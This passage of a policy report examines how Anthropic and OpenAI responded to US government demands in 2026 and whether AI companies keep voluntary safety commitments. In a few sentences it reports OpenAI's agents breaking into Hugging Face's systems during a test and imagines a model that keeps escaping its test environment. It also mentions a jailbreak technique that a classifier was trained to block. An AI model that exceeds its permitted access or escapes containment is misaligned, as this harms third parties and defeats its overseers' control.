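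Amodei stepped back from the talks, which reduced the friction, and his co-founder Tom Brown, the chief compute officer, met Lutnick, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to more than 100 American institutions, a number given in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and to Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

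The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable came back on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Officials accepted this fix to one technique. If they had insisted that Fable never help anyone find a flaw, the blog post *AI #173* might have been right that their condition was impossible to meet without making Fable much worse at writing code.

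Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic, the only source for this claim, is right, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that the department had found too weak to leave on the market.

Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He said he could reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these commitments.

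Anthropic described its side in more detail. It promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and staff to help test them. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government research, and help write a shared voluntary standard for the industry. It did not promise to withdraw a model on request, which is what officials had wanted on 12 June. But unlike most voluntary commitments, these promises carry a penalty, the threat of new controls, and Lutnick would decide whether Anthropic had broken them.

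The suspension also hurt customers. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in the UK had lost access overnight, SiliconANGLE reported. In the same article, SiliconANGLE warned that the ban could cost Anthropic substantial revenue and upset its plans to sell shares to the public. The fear about the share sale looks exaggerated in hindsight, since the company went ahead with its application in October.

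### OpenAI, 26 June to 9 July

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to release the model in stages but, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), did not expect officials to approve each customer. On 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back, OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies that the government had approved.

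Nobody had ordered OpenAI to do this. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was acting at the government's request, but that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It said it was complying because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Altman wrote on X that he had nothing against extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", as CNA quotes him.

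OpenAI also had its own reasons to go slowly. It had judged that Sol, the most capable version, fell short of the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. But it conceded that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. Some of the delay might therefore have happened without a government request, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

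The government kept testing the model during the preview. Altman told CNBC on 9 July that OpenAI had made "many changes" as a result, according to Mint. When testers found a problem, the company sometimes fixed it and sometimes argued that the behaviour was good. It is unclear from Altman's description how much the changes mattered. The Commerce Department approved a wider release after this testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, and the public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman called the process "very productive" and praised the government's technical skill, but by then he had his release and would need the same officials' goodwill for the next one.

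### An order and a request

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the demand | A request by telephone, then an order | A request |
| Models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, already released | GPT-5.6, not yet released |
| What stopped | All customer access | General release; about 20 companies had access |
| Length | 18 days until the controls ended | 13 days from preview to public launch |
| Penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties under the order | None stated |
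| Training | No direct restriction | No restriction |

Anthropic obeyed an order that it thought was wrong, at a bad time for its business. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". Anthropic still switched the models off that night and spent the next 18 days negotiating. This is good evidence that an American developer will obey a formal order to withdraw a model. But Anthropic faced prosecution if it ignored the order, so its compliance is little evidence of whether it would stop just because it had promised to.

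Requests are a better test, and Anthropic received two. It quickly cut off one telecoms company, but it did not take down its flagship product within 90 minutes. The second request was far more expensive to meet and came with almost no explanation, and we can't tell whether the expense or the lack of explanation mattered more. Cutting off one customer when asked doesn't show that Anthropic would cut off all of them.

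OpenAI granted a much larger request than the telecoms one, but only two weeks after Commerce had shown what it could do to a company that hesitated. "Companies will not screw with the White House", a person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios on 13 June. In July, Kessler similarly told the House committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path. The request to OpenAI carried no legal penalty, but its executives could easily imagine the letter that might come next. The case therefore shows how a company treats a request when it has reason to expect an order if it refuses. Such a request is much easier to grant than one it could safely ignore.

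Both companies also had reason to expect a short wait. OpenAI said it was cooperating in order to reach a full launch sooner. Anthropic made concessions for the same purpose, and US officials had told it that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. Companies lose this incentive if the government wants the halt itself rather than a safer product. A company asked to stop for a year, or until some distant scientific question is answered, gains nothing by cooperating in the first two weeks.

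Neither company had to give up much of its business. Both kept selling their older models and kept the weights of the new ones. The order came closest to restricting development by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models. They could not use Mythos 5 until 26 June, though Anthropic has not said how much research this delayed. Lutnick's letter did not prohibit Anthropic from training a successor.

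No official in June 2026 asked for anything like a 90-day halt to large training runs. Such a halt would delay the next model instead of the current one, and rivals abroad could use the time to catch up. The government focused on what customers might do with a finished model, including in its review of GPT-5.6. The Hugging Face breach that July began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, with no customer involved.

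## Which demands would companies refuse, and would governments make one?

In June 2026 the US administration pressed two companies, and both gave in. Four months earlier, Anthropic had refused a demand from the same administration, and it kept refusing after the administration punished it.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department had given Anthropic top-secret clearance with those limits in place, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions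 for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Amodei, quoted in Telegraph India, gave a different reason for each limit. He said fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but today's models were too unreliable to run them. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A powerful model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, and a clause limiting the government to lawful uses would not prevent that.

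Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the military would do than about who would decide. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the department's other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over it.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested that officials phone the company when they wanted an exception. The concern about supplier control is reasonable, because no commander would want to make that call in the middle of an operation.

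Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. He refused on 26 February and offered to help the military move to another supplier.

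The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and said the two sides were "very close", but they never reached a deal.

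### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws that let the department shut out a supplier. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" will. Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in separate courts, which reached opposite results partly because of this difference in wording.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the 2010 law and issued a permanent injunction. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by seeking to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but ruled that it could not punish one for its opinions.

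On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant, because the law concerns what a supplier does. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceit and sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

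On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts.

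Relations never broke down completely. The military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and the National Security Agency began using Mythos in the spring. But Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That complaint is broader than the two limits in the court record.

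The refusal was expensive, but Anthropic survived it. The company told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Yet it went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Amodei could not have foreseen this in February.

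### What the refusal reveals about a halt

The Pentagon dispute is limited evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a demand to halt, because the Pentagon wanted the company to do more, not less. Refusing the Pentagon in February cost Anthropic money, whereas refusing to halt would let it keep earning, so the dispute is no evidence that it would defy a halt to protect its revenue. If anything, the dispute is mildly encouraging, because the company was willing to lose business for the sake of caution, and a government demanding a halt would usually want caution too.

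The Pentagon dispute is less encouraging about halts that Anthropic thinks are mistaken. Amodei worried that much of the surveillance might be legal, and his case did not rest on the Pentagon's uses being illegal. He applied the company's own test to a demand from an elected government, and there is no reason to think he would treat a demand to halt differently. If Anthropic ever promised to stop when the government told it to, officials should expect an unspoken condition that the company finds the reason convincing.

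Companies could most easily refuse a halt that looked like punishment. Judge Lin's ruling gives Anthropic good reason to suspect that any demand aimed at it alone might not be about safety. A company would find it much harder to refuse if officials asked every developer for the same halt and published the test results behind it. It might still object to a long halt that left Chinese rivals free to continue. Amodei effectively ruled out such a halt in September. Other firms also want to keep some freedom to refuse. Four technology trade associations supported Anthropic in the appeals court, as did a group of OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity.

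OpenAI has set limits in a less confrontational way. Its contracts with the Pentagon also bar mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to the principles it published in July. It added that the role of companies is "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those limits are as firm as Anthropic's were, the Pentagon may care more about whether a supplier claims the final say than about the limits. A company that wanted to resist a halt could likewise negotiate over the details without ever refusing outright.

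The appeals court's ruling could also make some halt promises a liability for defence suppliers. The majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that a supplier will manipulate a product to "deny" its function, and Michael had justified the ban partly by the worry that Anthropic might make its software stop working. If a company publicly promises to withdraw its models whenever it judges them dangerous, a Pentagon lawyer could cite that promise as evidence of a supply chain risk. A promise to halt only when Washington demands it would be safer for a defence supplier, because the government would decide when to halt.

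Even a company that sincerely promised to halt might be unable to shut down the military's copies of its model. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. If the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to stop deployment everywhere, those copies would keep running until the military switched them off.

### Washington's answer to the calls for pacing

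When Amodei and Altman called for pacing AI development in September 2026, the administration showed little interest in making anyone slow down. On 19 September Trump said his government would do nothing to "stifle" AI, and announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control, 凤凰网科技 reported. Ten days later he promised never to hold back a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to the Associated Press (2026). He added that the United States was "leading by a lot". Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were due at the White House for lunch that day.

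David Sacks, who chairs the President's council of science advisers, gave the fullest reasoning. Asianet Newsable quotes his message to the two companies: "So go ahead and pace the frontier. You are the ones setting it." He argued that slowing down was in their interest anyway, because they could face huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and because customers already punished models that behaved unpredictably. He said that demanding regulation as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail.

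Sacks is right that the companies have commercial reasons to be careful, but those reasons protect customers better than they protect everyone else. Hugging Face was not the customer in July's attack, and no customer had asked for the agents that carried it out. Liability can compensate outsiders, but only after the harm and only up to what a company can pay. A company that slowed down only enough to satisfy its customers and lawyers could still run dangerous experiments in private.

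Kratsios, the White House science adviser who told worried companies just to stop, also said that the government had enough tools to deal with such problems and had used them before. So the administration is still willing to pull a particular product that alarms it, as it did with Fable. But it has shown no interest in stopping training at every company, and it lacks clear legal authority to do so. In December it was asking companies for outside auditors and internal controls by set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

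The companies reply that stopping alone achieves little. Anthropic made this argument in June. On 30 November, Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal development "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He had told CNBC in September that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", which goes a little further than his earlier statement that pacing does not mean stopping.

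Whether the reply works depends on what the company fears. If it fears its own model, because the model keeps escaping its test environment, then Kratsios is right and the company should stop. Nobody else has that model, and no rival's decision makes it safer to run. If the company fears what the whole industry will build within a year or two, stopping removes one builder but leaves most of the danger. Only a government, or an agreement among companies that a government allows, can deal with that danger.

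The companies therefore say that an industry-wide halt needs the government, while the government says that anyone who wants a halt can begin one, and both can hold these positions indefinitely without anyone stopping. Sacks has one good answer, that OpenAI and Anthropic are themselves at the frontier. If both stopped, the most advanced development would stop too, at least until Google, xAI or a Chinese developer caught up. But the two would need to coordinate, and Amodei has asked Washington for an antitrust waiver that would let companies do that. If the government tells companies to slow down on their own, it could at least grant the waiver.

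### Whose demand counts?

A frontier developer sells in many countries, and each government has different powers over it. The European Commission can take a model off the European market, but it cannot easily stop a training run in Texas. The United States can reach the American companies' staff, offices and most of their leaders, so a demand from Washington is the one that could stop their development. Such a demand can also affect people in other countries, as it did when British hospitals lost Fable in June.

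US officials do not always want the same thing. In February the Secretary of War threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. In June the Commerce Secretary ordered the company to withhold its two newest models from foreigners. A company that had promised to do whatever the government asked would have had to obey both.

A company could avoid this conflict by naming the office whose demand to halt development it will honour, and by agreeing to halt deployment in any country whose government demands it. This would be fair to foreign governments as regulators of their own markets, but it would not help them if the danger came from training in another country.

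China is the other government whose view matters most, because it could halt its own developers and because American companies say they cannot slow down for long unless China does too. It has less leverage over those companies than the European Union does. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude, so Beijing could not threaten to take away much business.

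So far Beijing has rejected the idea. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposals as fearmongering meant to preserve American supremacy, according to Faisal. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, senior advisers responded to the newer essays by Amodei and Altman. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount" and argued that regulators should not hold back AI because of "one concern or another". Gong Ke, who directs a government-linked institute on AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

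These men advise the Chinese government but do not speak for it, and they left more room for a halt than the headlines suggested. Gao accepted restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design limits or change their own goals. Many American safety researchers would restrict those systems first. Gong wanted AI safety to work like civil aviation, with strict requirements that still allow innovation, and aviation regulators do ground aircraft. Amodei had used the same comparison in June to argue for a power to block releases. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they set for it, which is a problem for all these proposals. If he is right, a rule limited to systems that change their own goals would probably take effect too late.

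The panellists also saw scope for cooperation with Washington on safety. After their September summit, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of incidents. But Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that the status of both is unclear, and that the senior officials on each side did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting in November. Kratsios said the aim of talking to China was to avoid shared risks. A joint demand for a halt would need far more trust than the two governments have shown.

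### Promises with an unlikely trigger

A sceptic could conclude from this that halt promises are worthless. If a 90-day halt would cost a company $5 billion, and its executives see a 2 percent chance of a demand in the next two years, the promise has an expected cost of $100 million. These figures are invented, but any small probability gives a similar result. In return, the company immediately gains some goodwill from regulators and the public. A company that intended to break its promise would expect to pay even less, so honest and dishonest companies would both make it, and the public would learn almost nothing from it.

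The same argument applies to requests for regulation. Amodei asked for a government power to block training two months after Trump vowed never to stifle AI, so he could expect to look responsible for a long time before any official used it. Sacks had voiced a similar suspicion in September.

A halt promise can be valuable even if a demand is unlikely. People buy fire insurance although their houses will probably not burn down, and the low risk of fire would be a poor reason for an insurer to refuse to put the policy in writing. The promise is for the rare case in which a government becomes alarmed about training and has no clear power to stop it. The terms are best agreed before then, while the company still thinks it is giving up little, because it would bargain much harder once a demand was close.

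The chance of a demand may also be higher than officials' statements suggest. On 2 June Trump signed an order that expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing, and ten days later the Commerce Department forced two models off the market. A serious accident could change the administration's position on training just as fast. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a company's promise, if it lasts, would then apply to demands from a president who might think differently about AI.

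A clear promise could make a demand more likely. Officials who expect a long court battle over their authority may not bother to ask for a halt. If every developer had already agreed to stop first and sue afterwards, asking would be much easier. Executives who understand this would see a precise promise as riskier than the sceptic's calculation implies, and a vague one as less risky.

The best answer to the sceptic is that none of the frontier developers appears to have put a halt promise in writing, though they should have been quick to do so if it burdened them so little. They may have thought it would earn too little goodwill to bother with. Or they may think that a demand is more likely, or a halt more damaging, than they admit, in which case a written promise would be worth having. The government could find out by asking each developer to sign a short undertaking naming the office that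 could demand a halt, the activities covered and the number of days. Some companies would sign, and the rest would have to give a reason for refusing.

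## Have AI companies kept the promises they made to governments?

AI companies have signed voluntary commitments with governments at the White House in 2023, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. None of the three sets lets a government demand a halt. But researchers have compared the first two with what the companies did afterward, and the results give some idea of how a company would treat a written promise to halt.

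### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies undertook to:

1. test their models by red-teaming, with both staff and outside experts;
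2. work towards sharing information about dangers with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on significant new models, including their limits and the safety tests;
7. give priority to research on risks to society;
8. develop AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

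The document's introduction says companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them, but none of the eight commitments requires a company to hold back a model that fails its tests.

The July text was also narrow. Its model-specific commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company releasing a model slightly weaker than the best one on the market did not have to red-team it or report on it. Most of the companies that joined in September were well behind the frontier and would have had almost no obligations under that text. The version they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

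### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. The commitment to reward outsiders, for example, became two indicators: whether the company offered bounties or prizes for finding flaws in its AI, and whether its existing bug bounty programme covered AI systems. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest with their colleagues.

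The companies scored an average of 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67, IBM scored 53, and Nvidia and Salesforce each scored 50. The others scored below 50, and Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
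| Recognising AI-generated content | 92% | Companies without audio or image models passed by default; the eight that make them averaged 84% |
| Public reports | 64% | All 16 companies reported what their models could do; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | The wording was too broad to score with much confidence |
| Sharing information | 53% | Two companies shared non-public information with the US government |
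| Red-teaming | 35% | Two companies covered every risk on the White House's list |
| Helping with society's problems | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 34% | Half the companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The last row has two averages because the paper's text gives Palantir no points for security and its detailed table gives it full marks.

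The White House asked companies for public reports on both their models' abilities and the safety tests run on them. Every company described its models' abilities, which also helps promote them, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations.

Protecting model weights matters most for a halt, because a halt cannot reach stolen copies. But a company's low score here may be partly due to prudence, since describing its defences in detail would help attackers. Companies have no such reason to keep bug bounties secret, because outsiders will not report flaws for a reward they have never heard of. The zeros there probably mean that the companies had not bothered to offer one.

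Wang and colleagues rejected some of the companies' claims. Meta counted publishing documents about its models as sharing information, but the researchers did not accept this because the commitment was to share more than the public already knew. Salesforce cited a bug bounty programme without saying that it covered AI.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and the reports were the only thing the companies had promised to publish. Each indicator has equal weight, so supporting a training scheme for workers counts as much as running a programme to catch insider threats. The researchers could not tell whether a company had changed its behaviour because of the pledge. All six top scorers were among the first signatories in July 2023. The researchers suspect that the first signatories did better because their businesses already matched the commitments.

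### After Biden

The companies said they meant the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, but the text does not specify whose regulations count. President Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025 did not cancel the commitments. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act now require some of the same reporting, so a signatory could argue that part of its pledge has expired.

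The best available evidence on which companies stood by their commitments comes from the weeks between Trump's election and his inauguration, when FedScoop asked all 16 whether they would keep them. *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that Inflection AI and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI pointed to posts in which Altman congratulated Trump, and Amazon, IBM and Salesforce made general remarks about responsible AI. The article quotes no answer from the other seven.

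A company that declined to comment may still have stood by its pledge, since it had little to gain by praising one president's policy to his successor. Public loyalty to the pledge was also a poor guide to compliance in the study, where Inflection and Scale AI scored about 40 percent or less, while Anthropic and Microsoft scored 80 and 73 percent. Still, a government that wants a halt promise to outlast an election should not rely on the companies to confirm that it has.

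### The Seoul pledge

The Seoul pledge included a commitment to stop developing or deploying a model if the company cannot control its risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge at the time as a commitment to "halt their models where they present extreme risks until they can make them safe", according to the UK government. He added that regulation would have to accompany it.

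*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy database AGORA, explains how the clause was supposed to work. Each company would publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them and give examples. The text says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Companies could change their approach if they published their reasons.

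Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the companies' frameworks, 12 of the 20 had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had not: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, 01.AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute in the UAE. The paper does not account for IBM or Samsung.

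Most of the twelve met the deadline. xAI had only a draft ready for Paris and published the final version in August 2025.

The pledge's most demanding clause applies only when a company crosses its own threshold, so it did not apply to the six companies that published nothing and had set no threshold.

### Would any threshold force a stop?

Publishing a framework was easier than fulfilling the rest of the pledge. Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in these frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

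These totals look worse than they are because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. They also judged only the written frameworks, so a careful company whose framework lacked detail would score badly. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which ranked third.

One criterion asked whether a company would put development on hold if it could not make its safeguards good enough. No company scored more than 50 percent. Four reached that mark:

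- OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its critical level of capability, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already on sale.
- Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawing a released model as a last resort. Its wording on deployment was weaker.
- Meta would stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model offered the same help to an attacker, Meta could carry on.
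- xAI said that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The other eight scored 25 percent or less. These scores are for the 2025 versions of the frameworks, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own.

Vague thresholds weaken even the better commitments. Many frameworks say that a model becomes dangerous when it gives "meaningful uplift", or real extra help, to someone trying to cause harm. Suppose a test found that amateurs completed 30 percent of the steps in making a dangerous pathogen with the model, compared with 20 percent without it. The company could call this increase too small to be meaningful and continue, and nobody outside could show that it had crossed its threshold. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for putting numbers on their thresholds. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to tell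 when a company has breached its thresholds, so most signatories that published a framework still fell short.

A competitor's behaviour could also change the threshold for halting. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserved the right to consider how much risk they would add to what others had already created. Anthropic's framework said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had built a similarly dangerous model without equivalent ones. This is defensible if one more dangerous model adds little risk. But a company would be most likely to use the clause in a close race, when a halt would set it back most.

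xAI has come closest to testing the system. Its draft framework included specific thresholds for hacking ability. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded them in cyber evaluations, according to Stelling and colleagues. It did so without a model card, the document in which developers normally report test results, although its framework promised to share them. The final framework came out the next month without the thresholds. xAI could reply that a draft does not bind anyone, and that is true. But the same company chose the threshold, released the model and then removed the threshold, and nothing in the Seoul pledge gave a government any way to intervene.

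### Late safety reports

Larger companies have also released models before publishing their safety results. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025, about three weeks before the safety report, and published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released that April. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and about three weeks later published a model card that critics found thin. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge.

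Both companies argued that the usual rules did not apply. Google called its release experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI's argument is better, because the White House and Seoul texts both focus on the most advanced models and OpenAI already had stronger models than GPT-4.1. Google's argument is weak, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the best models in the world and the public could use it, and the 2023 commitment covers public releases whatever the company calls them.

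A company that had promised to halt could make a similar argument, accepting the promise in full but saying that the model in question was experimental or slightly below the frontier. A fixed computing threshold, like the one in Anthropic's legislative proposal, would leave much less room for that argument.

### Testing before release

Companies' record on government testing is the closest available evidence of whether they would keep a promise to halt. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. Later that year, the institute and its US counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

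In August 2024 those two companies signed agreements to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. At the end of that year, they were the only two of the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments to earn a point from Wang and colleagues for sharing information with the government. The other 14 had joined a consortium run by the US institute, but the researchers found no evidence that they used it to share confidential information.

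The American institute is now called CAISI. By the summer of 2026, early access had become more common for both companies, but Trump's June order kept it voluntary.

Companies now argue more about how long testing should last and what happens afterwards. An agreement to let officials test a model does not oblige the company to hold it back when the results are bad. The companies and the institute did not publish the full terms of the 2024 agreements, so outsiders cannot rule out such an obligation, but the public descriptions mention only access, research and feedback. On their frameworks, all twelve companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators find.

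### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments and the Seoul pledge, and had scored higher than Nvidia in the 2025 study.

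The accord runs to one page and asks each company for four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems;
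3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three and receives their reports.

The first layer improves on the 2023 commitments, which dealt mainly with testing models before release. Monitoring must now cover training, and the controls must ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face's systems two months earlier.

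In other respects the accord commits companies to less than the Seoul pledge did. It sets no thresholds and never mentions stopping. When the controls reveal a problem, the company must ensure it is "remediated", but the company decides what counts as a remedy and whether to continue training in the meantime. The accord has no penalties and, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), creates no new regulatory requirements. The FTC might treat a false claim of compliance as deception, but a company that openly ignored the accord would break no law.

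Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company will choose its own auditor, which will report its findings to the company's board. None of the accord's four layers requires the company to share those findings with the government or the public. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

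The administration has since put some pressure behind the accord. In October the new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on dates, which CNA reports from a White House statement:

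| Date | What the companies should have done | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
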